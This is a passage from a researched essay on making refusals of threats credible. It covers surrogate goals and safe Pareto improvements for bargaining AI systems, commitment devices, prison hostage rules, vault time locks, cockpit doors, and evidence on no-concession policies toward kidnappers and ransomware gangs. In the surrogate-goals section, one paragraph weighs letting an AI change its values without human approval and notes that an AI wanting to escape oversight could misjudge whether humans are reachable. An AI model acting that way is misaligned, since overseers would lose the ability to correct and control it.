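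This doesn't deter anyone, since the threatener still gets as many concessions as before. But a target that refuses every threat could also use it to limit the harm from threateners who ignore its policy.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center in April 2026, explains that surrogate goals arguably work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. A system that already aims to protect the file will be careful about provoking threats to it. If the hospital instead fixed its demands first, knowing that only the file would be lost, it could be reckless, and the other side would have no reason to cooperate.

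Human overseers can't use the idea so directly, because an engineer can't decide to care as much about a meaningless file as about a career. The Center notes that the agent doesn't have to change its preferences if it has a policy of yielding as though it had, but the threatener would have to believe that people would follow such a policy.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé define it for players who submit programs that can read one another. If *p* is the pair of programs they would have used, an improvement is a transformation *f* such that

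*u*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*p*)

for every player *i* and every possible *p*. The players needn't agree on what is fair, or even on what would have happened otherwise.

Their main construction is renegotiation, in which each program first bargains as it would have done anyway. If that leads to conflict and both programs renegotiate, each proposes a less destructive outcome, and they accept it if the proposals match. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents deciding what values a successor should have. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and the second will set off a doomsday device if they can't agree. With renegotiation, they still make incompatible demands and fight for control, but nobody sets off the device. In another version, the two sides agree to honour the result of a simulated war.

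Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through a game of chicken in which the second driver has an extra option, to concede. Conceding gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never concede, because swerving is always better for them. Before playing, the drivers agree to choose between two tokens, "dare" and "swerve", and to let the tokens determine what they do in the real game and who pays whom.

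| Tokens chosen (first, second) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How they produce the new payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery between a crash and both swerving |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes; first pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes; first pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes; first pays 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the token game has the same strategic structure as the original. Drivers should therefore make the same choices and have the same expectations of winning as before. But if both dare, they now really crash only five times in twelve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested such schemes on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments made improvements substantially more common and larger than under earlier methods. If the players can also sell an outside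 investor a contract tied to the tokens, an improvement exists in almost any game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss.

Agents may reject an improvement even if it would help all of them. If failed bargaining does less harm, an agent may demand more, and the other side, foreseeing this, may refuse to take part. The two sides may also insist on different improvements, which recreates the original conflict. DiGiovanni reports that the 2024 paper gives conditions under which agents avoid these problems, and under which none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others. One condition is that an agent's demands stay the same whether or not its counterpart takes part. The agents must also be able to verify what the other would have done in different circumstances, which is hard when the other is an AI system nobody can interpret and even harder when it is an engineer.

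DiGiovanni also worries that developers will rule out these arrangements by accident. A developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult humans, and thinks this would add very little risk. I'm less sure, because the system itself would have to judge whether it could still consult humans, and a system that wanted to escape oversight would have a reason to judge wrongly.

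## How institutions make a refusal binding

A threatener has little reason to believe a bank, prison or government that merely announces it will refuse. Two computer programs that can read each other's code can check whether a refusal is real, but a threatener cannot inspect an institution this way, because its decisions come from people who change jobs, disagree with one another and may behave differently when frightened.

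Schelling (1980) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that it is easier to prove something true than something false, so someone who wants others to believe that he can't give way should make it true. His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price the house would cost him over $21,000, so he will walk away, and he only has to show the seller the contract to prove it.

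The seller's best response is to pay the third person to cancel the bet. A modest payment should be enough, because that person collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Schelling concludes that most such contracts only shift the negotiation to somebody else, though the buyer could make this response expensive by betting with many people at once. The arrangements institutions use against extortion have the same weakness, because somebody can usually still undo them and a threatener may be able to reach that person.

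### A reputation for refusing

An institution that expects many threats can publicly refuse the early ones so that later threateners expect a refusal too. Selten found that standard game theory doesn't support this strategy, even though it sounds like common sense.

Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, imagined a chain with branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Although this isn't extortion, the chain has the same problem as a target of extortion. It would rather be left alone, but once a rival opens a shop, it loses less by sharing the market than by fighting.

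In the twentieth and last town, the chain has no rivals left to frighten off, so it will share the market. The nineteenth rival can work this out. A price war in the nineteenth town can't change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain will share there too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first town. By this reasoning, every rival enters and the chain never fights. Yet a price war in the first town looks like a good investment, since it might frighten off the other nineteen rivals. Selten called this conflict a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning", and thought that explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality.

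Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, proposed a smaller change to the model. They kept the players fully rational but left the rivals slightly unsure whether the chain prefers a price war to sharing the market. It might if its costs are unusually low or its owner enjoys price wars. A chain with that preference is "tough" and always fights. An ordinary chain would rather share the market, but it can imitate a tough one.

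Suppose a rival gains ½ if the chain shares and loses ½ if it fights, so the rival stays out whenever a fight is more likely than not. Suppose also that the rivals at first think there is a one-in-ten chance that the chain is tough. The game then goes as follows, where the last two rows assume the chain has fought every rival who entered.

| Rivals left, including this one | Chance that the chain is tough | Chance that it would fight | What the rival does |
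|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more | 10% | 100% | Stays out |
| Four | 10% | 80% | Stays out |
| Three | 10% | 40% | Enters |
| Two, after one fight | 25% | 50% | Either |
| One, after two fights | 50% | 50% | Either |

With five or more rivals left, even an ordinary chain would fight, because sharing the market once would prove that it isn't tough, and every later rival would enter. Near the end it has less to protect and fights only some of the time, such as one time in three when three rivals are left. Including the tough chains, the overall chance of a fight at that point is 40%. A quarter of the chains that fight are tough, so after a fight the next rival has more reason to worry than the previous one did.

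With the same gains and losses, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is tough keeps rivals out as long as more than ten of them remain. A tough chain is like the proud victim Schwarz described, who would rather be ruined than submit. A few such people could protect many calculating ones if threateners can't tell them apart. Schelling had heard, only secondhand, that patients in mental hospitals seem to cultivate attitudes that make disciplinary threats useless against them.

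Even less doubt can be enough to keep rivals out. Suppose every rival knows that the chain is ordinary, but none is sure that the others know. The chain may then fight any rival that enters, to avoid showing the others that it is ordinary, and each rival, foreseeing this, stays out. Kreps and Wilson credit the point to the economist Paul Milgrom, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982) work out the argument in full. Selten's unravelling works only if everyone knows that the chain is ordinary, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end, which is rarely true of real institutions.

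Refusing extortion, though, can do far more harm than a price war does. For the engineer with the damaging files, one refusal is worse than yielding by 8, while preventing each later threat is worth only 2. A refusal therefore has to prevent more than four later threats to be worthwhile. Someone who expects to be threatened only once can't use this device. An institution may face dozens of threats, but the official who decides may be about to retire. If that official gives each future threat less than 80% of the weight of the one before it, even preventing an endless series of threats is worth less than 8, and the official gives in.

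A reputation is also easy to lose. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson describe, sharing the market once convinces everybody that the chain is ordinary, and fighting afterwards doesn't change their minds. They also assume that every rival sees everything that came before. But victims of extortion often settle quietly, so a threatener who hears only of refusals may still suspect secret payments.

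The threatener may also have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson consider a single rival who meets the chain repeatedly and might also be tough. Each side then keeps fighting, hoping the other will give up first, even if both are almost certain to lose money for a while. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes a related model in which a government doesn't know how strong a terrorist group is and judges by the size of its first attacks. The government gives in to groups whose attacks exceed some threshold. It will sometimes regret this, because a weak group can spend most of its resources on its first attacks to look strong.

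### Captives who can give no orders

A prison can't sacrifice a few hostages to build a reputation for refusing demands, but it can ensure that the people inmates are most likely to seize have no power to grant demands once captured. The rule for American federal prisons, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Hostage Situation Management* (1996), still in force in July 2026, is that "captive staff have no authority and their directives shall be disregarded." The Federal Bureau of Prisons' accompanying staff instructions, also titled *Hostage Situation Management* (1996), extend this to captives of every rank, on the ground that anyone in captivity is acting under duress.

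Suppose inmates seize the warden and make her phone the officer at the gate with an order to open it. Without the rule, the officer has to choose between disobeying a superior and letting the inmates out. The rule removes the warden's authority as soon as she is taken hostage, so the officer can treat her order as if an inmate had given it. This applies whether she gives the order out of fear or because she has sincerely changed her mind. Inmates who know this gain nothing by seizing her instead of a junior officer, unless they think her colleagues outside will give up more to get her back.

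Those colleagues still have authority, so the prison also needs rules for them. In federal prisons, they may not negotiate over releasing the captors, providing weapons, exchanging hostages or granting immunity from prosecution, so they can still discuss food, medical care or a complaint about conditions. The Oregon Department of Corrections' *Post Orders* (2018) go further and forbid staff to honour any demand in a hostage-taking, or even to consider requests for drugs, alcohol or transport.

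The federal rule may be easier to believe than Oregon's, although Oregon's sounds firmer. An Oregon official who trades sandwiches for a doctor's visit to a wounded hostage has broken the rule, and inmates may wonder what else the official would concede. Schelling warned that a concession can expose an earlier commitment as a fraud and make the other side doubt the next one. A federal official could make the same trade without weakening the ban on releasing anyone. The narrower federal rule also keeps the captors talking.

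The rule can deter inmates only if they know about it before taking a hostage. *Hostages*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, requires prisons to tell all inmates, visitors and staff that nobody will recognise hostages for bargaining purposes. Staff have to know the rule too, because it depends on how the officer at the gate reacts when a colleague is screaming down the telephone. In Oregon, security staff must reread their post orders every month, and managers must interview, test or drill them at least once a quarter. Nobody may change those orders by memo or handwritten note. The method is to settle the decision in advance and rehearse it until carrying it out requires very little thought.

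Under *Hostages*, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's rule for its jails, the department will not consider allowing an inmate who holds one of its employees hostage to escape "under any circumstances". The next sentence allows exceptions if the sheriff, the undersheriff or an appointed assistant sheriff personally approves them. There is good reason for such a clause, since no one can foresee every emergency. But it also shows inmates which officials to pressure, and those officials would have to explain an employee's death to the public.

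The rules do little to deter inmates who take hostages out of anger or to draw attention to a grievance, because those inmates don't need anyone to open a gate. The rules may still help to contain them.

### Locks that the person under threat can't open

Unlike a rule against opening a door, a lock that the people on the spot can't open doesn't depend on their compliance. In the nineteenth century, a bank's cashier usually knew the combination of the vault, and robbers learned to go to cashiers' homes and force it out of them. In January 1876, masked men broke into the house of the cashier of the Northampton National Bank in Massachusetts, tortured him until he gave them the combination, and took more than a million dollars in cash and securities from the vault.

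Three years earlier, the lockmaker James Sargent had begun selling a remedy, a clockwork time lock mounted on the inside of the vault door. At closing time, an employee wound it to run until the bank reopened, and the bolts would not move before then, even for someone with the right combination. Robbers who tortured the cashier at midnight might learn the combination, but they could not use it to open the vault before morning.

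Customers could see the bank open at the same hour every day, and banks had good reason to advertise the time lock. Its main drawback was that it also kept out the owners. If the clockwork stopped, the bank might have to drill through its own door, so makers put two or three clocks in each lock, any one of which could release the bolts. Someone shut in the vault by accident had to wait until morning, which is one reason vaults have emergency air vents.

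Shops and pharmacies use a milder version, a safe that opens several minutes after someone enters the code. A robber can still get what is inside, but has to wait in the shop while the police may be on their way. The delay hurts a robber far more than it hurts an honest manager. Few other devices of this kind treat the two so differently, which makes a delay attractive where a permanent lock would be too dangerous. A notice on the door announces the delay, since a robber who doesn't expect it may attack the clerk for being slow.

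Schelling gives the example of the secret ballot, which takes away voters' ability to prove how they voted. An employer who threatens to dismiss anyone who votes for the wrong candidate will never learn whom to dismiss, so the voters can ignore him. The secrecy has to be compulsory, because if voters could choose to show their ballots, the employer would demand to see them, and keeping a ballot private would look like disobedience.

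The secret ballot is consistent with Schelling's point that a reputation for refusing needs an audience. It hides the vote from the threatener, whereas hiding a concession from the public makes yielding easier.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators in the United States and elsewhere required cockpit doors that withstand bullets and forced entry, and required crews to keep them locked in flight. A hijacker in the cabin can threaten passengers and flight attendants, but they cannot give him access to the controls. The pilots can still open the door, so it protects the aircraft only if they are also trained to keep it shut, whatever they hear from the cabin.

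The designers of the locked cockpit door had to allow for pilots who fall ill. On the Airbus A320, cabin crew can type an emergency code that unlocks the door after a short delay. But a hijacker could force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so the pilots have a switch that rejects the request and disables the keypad for several minutes. This makes the code useless to a hijacker as long as somebody in the cockpit is conscious and doing their job.

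On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the aircraft to descend. The captain tried to break the door down but failed. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The door worked as intended. Its designers had assumed that danger would come from the cabin, so they gave the final say to whoever was in the cockpit. Removing the switch would have let the captain back in, but it would also have let in any hijacker willing to hurt a flight attendant. The lock couldn't respond differently to the two cases, because in both someone outside enters a valid code and someone inside says no. Within days, Europe's aviation regulator recommended keeping two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, a measure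 that adds a person instead of changing the lock. The regulator relaxed this advice the following year and let airlines assess the risk themselves.

A physical barrier can also divert attackers to other targets. Sandler and Arce report that when American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists immediately turned from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping people. This is a success for an airline, but a government responsible for both the airports and the people on the street has to count kidnappings as well as hijackings.

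### Moving the decision out of reach

The people who decide whether to refuse are often the ones who would suffer for it. An institution can avoid this by giving the decision to someone the threat doesn't affect. The engineer has so much to lose by refusing only because the files are about that engineer. A colleague with nothing to hide would lose 2 by yielding and nothing by refusing. The colleague's refusal is believable without a pledge, a penalty or a reputation for toughness, because anybody in that position would want to refuse.

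Schelling describes two ways that negotiating through an agent can strengthen a refusal. First, the agent's instructions may be hard to change. If a company's board authorises someone to pay up to $16,000 for a house and then doesn't meet again for several months, no argument or threat can make the agent pay more. American trade negotiators are in a similar position when Congress has fixed their limits by law and won't reconvene in time to alter them. Second, the agent may have different interests from the person who would otherwise decide. Schelling's example is a motor insurer, which can threaten to go to court over a small claim more believably than a driver can, because it has to consider all its future claims.

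When hostages are taken in a federal prison, the negotiators who talk to the captors can't decide anything and only carry messages to a command centre. The warden, who can decide and probably knows the hostages, ordinarily stays out of the conversation. A captor who puts a knife to someone's throat and demands an answer within a minute is therefore talking to a person who truthfully can't give one.

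Schelling also noticed that a limited agenda can protect negotiators. Suppose two countries are discussing tariffs on cheese and cars, and one wants to threaten a purely spiteful tariff on something else. If the other country's representatives have no authority to discuss anything except cheese and cars, the first country has to save the threat for another occasion. In general, he wrote, protection against extortion depends on "refusal, unavailability, or inability, to negotiate". Negotiators usually ask for complete flexibility, and Schelling thought they were often wrong to.

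When an institution gives a decision to someone else, a threatener who learns who that is can threaten them instead. Institutions sometimes respond by requiring two people to act together, so that frightening one isn't enough. In December 2004, robbers in Belfast held the families of two Northern Bank officials at the same time, and the two men helped them take £26.5 million from the vault. Dividing authority among more people, or keeping their names secret, makes such a plan harder but not impossible.

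Leaving the decision to someone with no personal stake has a drawback even when it works. The colleague who loses nothing if the files are released will also refuse when yielding would have been better for everyone concerned. The colleague may refuse a trivial request just to avoid paperwork, even if the refusal ends the engineer's career. People who let a stranger decide their fate have to hope that the stranger cares about them enough to notice an exceptional case, but not so much that a threatener can exploit it.

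### Why governments break the pledge

National governments ought to be good at refusing hostage-takers' demands. The ministers who decide are rarely hostages themselves, they expect to face more hostage-takers later, and many governments have publicly said that they never bargain. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to commit to such a policy in advance.

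In their model, as Sandler and Arce describe it, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely an attempt to take hostages is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to make the attempt. If they succeed, the government either gives in or doesn't. Let *f* be the chance that the attempt fails and *p* the chance that the government gives in once the terrorists have hostages. If a concession is worth *M* to the terrorists, holding hostages without winning one is worth *N*, and a failed attempt costs them *F*, they go ahead when

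(1 − *f*)[*pM* + (1 − *p*)*N*] > *fF*.

A pledge never to bargain is supposed to reduce *p* to zero. If *N* is also zero, the left-hand side is zero and the terrorists don't attack. But hostage-takers often value the publicity, which makes *N* positive. If *N* is 1 and *F* is 4, a group that fully believes the pledge will still attack unless it expects more than one attempt in five to fail. For a group that welcomes martyrdom, even failure may be a gain, and then neither the pledge nor any amount of protection will stop it.

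The pledge has a further weakness, because the government makes it before knowing who the hostages will be. Suppose that giving in always does the government 20 units of harm, including the harm from encouraging other hostage-takers. Refusing does 5 units of harm for nine hostages in ten and 50 for the tenth, who might be a senior official or a child whose capture is front-page news. The government may be sincere when it promises to refuse, and it will keep its word nine times in ten. In the tenth case, refusing does 30 more units of harm than giving in. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, meaning that the planner will want to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out.

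If a government keeps its pledge for nine hostages in ten, terrorists who seize people at random can expect a concession one time in ten, but those who can choose will take the people for whom the government would give in, and can expect a concession every time. A pledge that holds in most cases may therefore change whom terrorists take more than whether they take anyone.

Sandler and Arce give two examples of governments known for refusing to concede that nevertheless made a deal or were prepared to make one. In 1985 and 1986, the Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three American hostages, Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen. In May 1974, Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren seized by gunmen in the town of Maalot. In a later survey, *Terrorism* (2007), Sandler and Arce count at least five unstated assumptions behind the policy of never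 conceding and argue that they seldom hold in practice.

Lapan and Sandler also studied a version with several rounds, in which a government that gives in damages its reputation. This gives it more reason to refuse, but it will still concede if the hostage is valuable enough to outweigh the damage. Sandler and Arce therefore suggest taking the choice away from the government, for instance by a constitutional amendment, or attaching a heavy punishment to breaking the pledge. Schelling mentions an older example, an English law that made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, and some modern states forbid families or companies to pay ransoms.

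In the example above, a penalty of 15 would raise the government's loss if it gave in from 20 to 35, and it would still give in for the tenth hostage. A penalty of 40 would raise that loss to 60, and the government would keep its pledge, provided that somebody would impose the penalty on ministers who had just brought a child home alive. If terrorists still seized the tenth hostage, because they wanted publicity or hadn't believed the law, the government would refuse and lose 50.

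## What no-concession policies have achieved against kidnappers and ransomware gangs

For half a century, some governments have given in to kidnappers more often than others, and comparing their records gives a rough test of whether refusing reduces the number of threats. More recently, a few governments have banned public bodies from paying ransomware gangs. Neither case is a randomized experiment, and what a government announces often differs from what kidnappers get.

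### The American policy on paper and in practice

In March 1973, gunmen from the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum, Sudan. Their demands included the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had murdered Senator Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked President Nixon about this, he said the government would not give in to blackmail. The gunmen heard his answer on the news, and hours later they killed two Americans and a Belgian. Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking in 1972 at the American research organisation RAND, describes how Nixon's reply became general policy in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018).

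The policy binds only the federal government. It discourages families and companies from paying ransoms but doesn't stop them, and it lets other governments make concessions to free Americans. In 1985, hijackers who had forced an American airliner to land in Lebanon demanded the release of more than 700 prisoners held by Israel. Israel freed some during the negotiations and 700 more after the last hostages came home. Washington could still say that it had conceded only a promise not to retaliate against Lebanon.

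The government has also broken its own policy. While the Reagan administration was secretly trading arms for hostages, the captors in Lebanon seized more people, which gave them more hostages to trade. In 2014, the Obama administration exchanged Taliban prisoners for an American sergeant, Bowe Bergdahl. Officials regarded this as an ordinary wartime exchange, but a kidnapper might not distinguish it from a concession to hostage-takers.

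*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compared countries by how often kidnappers holding their citizens won concessions. Jenkins gives the paper's figures.

| Hostages' nationality | Concessions, 1978–2000 | Concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% of cases | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
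| Ten countries reputed to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions slightly more often for American hostages than for hostages from the ten countries reputed to pay, which include France, Germany and Italy. Some of the concessions for Americans probably came from other governments, but that made no difference to the kidnappers' incentives. After 2001, kidnappers still won a concession for about one American in ten. The research on this policy therefore compares countries whose citizens bring kidnappers a concession one time in ten with countries where the rate is one in four. A kidnapper who needs only a 5% chance of success, like the threatener in the earlier example, would find it worthwhile to take hostages from either group.

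### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

Brandt and colleagues used a Poisson changepoint model, which treats kidnappings as rare events that occur at some underlying rate and estimates when that rate shifted. They estimated that kidnappers' recent success in winning concessions led to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and between 26% and 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013. An earlier study by Brandt and Sandler, cited in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012), estimated that each concession leads to two or three more abductions.

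Brandt and colleagues conclude that by refusing concessions, the United States and Britain avoided an 87% rise in the typical monthly rate of kidnappings of their citizens. This estimates what would have happened under another policy, so the number of Americans kidnapped need not have fallen. Jenkins counts 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with one year's data missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. The count was highest in the 1990s, long after Nixon's announcement. But the average is only eight a year, so one active gang can change the trend.

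It is also hard to tell whether concessions cause kidnappings. A group that is growing stronger may win more concessions and take more hostages even if neither causes the other. Location also affects who is taken. After 2001, al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French colonies in North Africa, where they could find Europeans more easily than Americans. Secret payments could bias the results the other way. If a government pays and denies it, researchers may record the case as a refusal, and any kidnappings the payment encourages will seem to follow one.

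New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) uses a simpler comparison and reaches a different conclusion. The Washington research institute listed 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage abroad since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French people and 137 Britons. It sees no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point, the US military academy, also found no discernible rise in kidnappings of French people, despite France's reputation for paying. They think kidnappers mostly seize whoever is in the wrong place.

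These counts don't show how many people of each nationality were within the kidnappers' reach. If equal numbers of Americans and French people were in dangerous places, each American's risk was more than 50% higher than each French person's, but if there were twice as many Americans, it was about a fifth lower. New America's comparison therefore makes it unlikely that refusing concessions gives a country's citizens very strong protection, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

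Another possibility is that refusing works but protects all Westerners equally. If kidnappers don't know a Westerner's nationality until after the abduction, a French ransom makes kidnapping any Westerner more attractive, and an American refusal makes it less so. Comparing nationalities would then show no difference, even if a refusal by every country would make kidnapping collapse. This could explain New America's counts, but it doesn't fit Brandt and colleagues' claim that American and British refusals protected Americans and Britons in particular.

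### When kidnappers find someone else to pay

Early cases in Latin America show how conceding can make matters worse. In September 1969, Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. The following year it released 40 for the German ambassador, and then agreed to release 70 for the Swiss one. In 1970, Uruguay refused to release 150 prisoners for Dan Mitrione, a kidnapped American adviser, although American officials were privately urging it to do whatever would save him. The guerrillas killed him and kept kidnapping people, often for publicity.

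Argentina's government also refused to make concessions, but this protected its officials only by making businessmen the better target. The guerrillas turned to companies and raised their demands from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. After taking one Coca-Cola executive, they took two more in quick succession. Uruguay's guerrillas needed about thirty bank robberies to raise a million dollars, which Argentina's could raise with a single kidnapping.

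By the mid-1970s kidnapping had declined in all three countries, although their policies differed. Jenkins attributes this mostly to the destruction of the groups responsible, though he doesn't endorse the governments' brutal methods. The United States has kept kidnappings by criminals uncommon through more acceptable means. American families routinely pay ransoms in these domestic cases, often with the FBI's help, but the crime is rare because kidnappers are very likely to go to prison.

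Jenkins also lists reasons why a policy of refusal may not affect kidnappers. Some have never heard of it or don't believe it. Many don't care, because they want money from a family or a concession from a local government. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings in his data, and he thinks most of them were criminals after money. Others want publicity, protection from air strikes, or an excuse to kill a hostage and blame the government.

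### What happens to the hostages

The evidence is clearer about people whom kidnappers have already taken. The numbers in this table are New America's, or follow from them.

| Hostages' nationality | Taken, 2001–2016 | Murdered by captors | Share murdered |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10% |
| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4% |

Of the hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union (not counting Britons) went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans.

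Jihadists might have killed more Americans under any policy, because they regarded the United States as their main enemy and American aircraft were bombing the Islamic State (ISIS). The French cases make it less likely that this explains the whole difference. Loertscher and Milton point out that jihadists also see France as a supporter of governments they despise, yet French hostages were much more likely to come home.

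Hostages with the same captors also fared differently by nationality. ISIS released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria but none of the four Americans. It murdered three of the Americans, and the fourth died in captivity. If nationality had made no difference, the chance that all 14 released hostages would be European was about one in 320. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of refusing ransoms from the effect of bombing ISIS.

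According to West Point figures that Jenkins quotes, jihadists murdered 32% of the British hostages they held, while other kidnappers murdered 6%. Many of the other kidnappers wanted cash, which relatives or employers could pay whatever the government's policy was.

New America argues that France's experience shows the danger of refusing to pay ransoms. In 2010 President Sarkozy announced a tougher approach after a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau, whose captors then killed him. Of the 16 French hostages in the database who died, 12 died after that raid. But France kept paying some kidnappers, and the new approach combined fewer ransoms with more rescue attempts, so the deaths reflect the danger of rescues as well as of refusing to pay. At least four of the later deaths occurred during rescues or in reprisal for real or threatened raids. Across the whole database,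 one in five attempts to rescue a hostage from jihadists resulted in the hostage's death. In 2014, Pierre Korkie, a South African, died during an American raid in Yemen, hours before his captors were due to free him for a ransom of $200,000.

### Italy freezes the families' money

Between 1974 and 1984 Italian criminals kidnapped an average of 46 people a year for ransom. A March 1991 law was meant to make paying impossible by requiring magistrates to freeze the assets of the victim and the victim's close family, as some already did at their own discretion. Kidnapping for ransom had largely died out by the mid-1990s, and the law often gets some of the credit.

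Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, give the law much less credit. They assembled a database of 654 kidnappings, many by the ’Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in southern Italy. Kidnappings had already fallen sharply before the law, and averaged about ten a year from 1985 to 1994. Over the same years, drug trafficking became a safer way to make money, and the authorities introduced harsher prison conditions and better-coordinated police units. Officers also killed four men at Luino who were about to kidnap someone. Barbieri and Mete think that pressure from voters, who were angry that the government couldn't protect people, explains much of the state's new determination.

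They also think people very probably kept paying after 1991. Families found other ways to pay, and officials seem to have kept using secret funds and intermediaries to get hostages released. Archives are unlikely to contain proof of this, so nobody can say how much less money the kidnappers received.

The case of Cesare Casella shows how little control a family could gain by either paying or refusing. Kidnappers seized him in Pavia in January 1988 and took him to Calabria. His family paid a billion lire that August, worth about a million euros in 2021, but the kidnappers told them to consider it a first instalment. A magistrate then froze the relatives' bank accounts. The kidnappers raised their demand to five billion lire, then lowered it to one billion, and an attempt to ambush them led to the capture of one man. After 743 days in captivity, Casella got loose from the stake they had tied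 him to and walked to a nearby house.

Detotto and colleagues studied how the law affected the length of kidnappings in Sardinia. They expected that families would either pay within days, before the authorities could act, or need much longer to raise money through friends. Their data cover 134 victims who survived. After 1991, the kidnappings do seem to split into some that lasted a few days and others that averaged about 200 days. The average from 1960 to 2010 was 57 days.

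The statistical support for this is weaker than they suggest. Only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law. Their first model found no clear effect on duration. In a second test, the law's estimated effect on the share of very short kidnappings has 47 zeros after the decimal point, which is hard to treat as an effect. A third model does find that the law shortened kidnappings, but only if we assume they would otherwise have kept getting longer, as they had in earlier decades.

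The law may also have made recorded cases a less reliable measure of its effect, since some of the fall after 1991 could be a fall in reporting. Barbieri and Mete believe that families reported almost all kidnappings over the era as a whole. But once reporting one meant losing access to their money, families had a strong reason to keep quiet, especially if they could settle the matter in a day or two.

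The Sardinian study also cannot show whether the law led to more deaths, because it leaves out the 28 victims who died. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon (2019), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, an encyclopedia entry, conclude that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may lead to longer captivity and more deaths. There is firmer evidence that another tough policy led to more deaths. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that deaths became more common when Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, because murdering the victim then added less to the sentence. The trend reversed after Italy also raised the penalty for murder.

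### Bans on paying ransomware gangs

In June 2019 two small Florida cities, Riviera Beach and Lake City, paid ransomware gangs a total of roughly $1 million. A Florida law that took effect in July 2022 now prohibits state agencies, counties and municipalities from paying ransoms. North Carolina passed a stricter ban in late 2021. It also prohibits state agencies and local governments from communicating with attackers, so officials can't negotiate to buy time.

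Extortionists still threaten public bodies in both states. In 2024 a gang called RansomHub published data it had stolen from Florida's Department of Health. That December, a hacker stole the records of pupils and teachers from PowerSchool, whose software many American schools use. North Carolina's ban did not cover PowerSchool, which paid a ransom in return for a promise that the data would be deleted. But the following May, extortionists used the same data to threaten individual school districts, including some in North Carolina that could not legally reply.

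These incidents don't show whether the bans reduced attacks. To find out, researchers would have to compare public bodies in the two states with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the bans. Florida's law makes this harder because it also requires public bodies to report ransomware within twelve hours, so recorded attacks could rise even if actual attacks fell. Many gangs may also learn about a state's ban only after locking its files.

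After a consultation in 2025, the Home Office confirmed that Britain would ban all public sector bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure from paying ransoms. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this would extend a ban that already applies to government departments. Other businesses would have to notify the government before paying, and certain victims would have to report attacks, according to Pinsent Masons, another law firm. Goodwin's *The UK’s Ransomware Strategy* still described all three measures as proposals in February 2026, so there is no record yet by which to judge the wider ban.

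Lawyers have already pointed out how the ban might go wrong. A commentary on Mondaq, a website that republishes legal articles, calls the deterrent effect untested and warns that attacks on essential services could cause longer outages if operators can't pay. Slaughter and May think gangs may turn to private companies outside the ban, much as Argentina's guerrillas turned to businessmen. Suppliers are an obvious target because, as Goodwin notes, attackers already use small ones to get into larger organisations.

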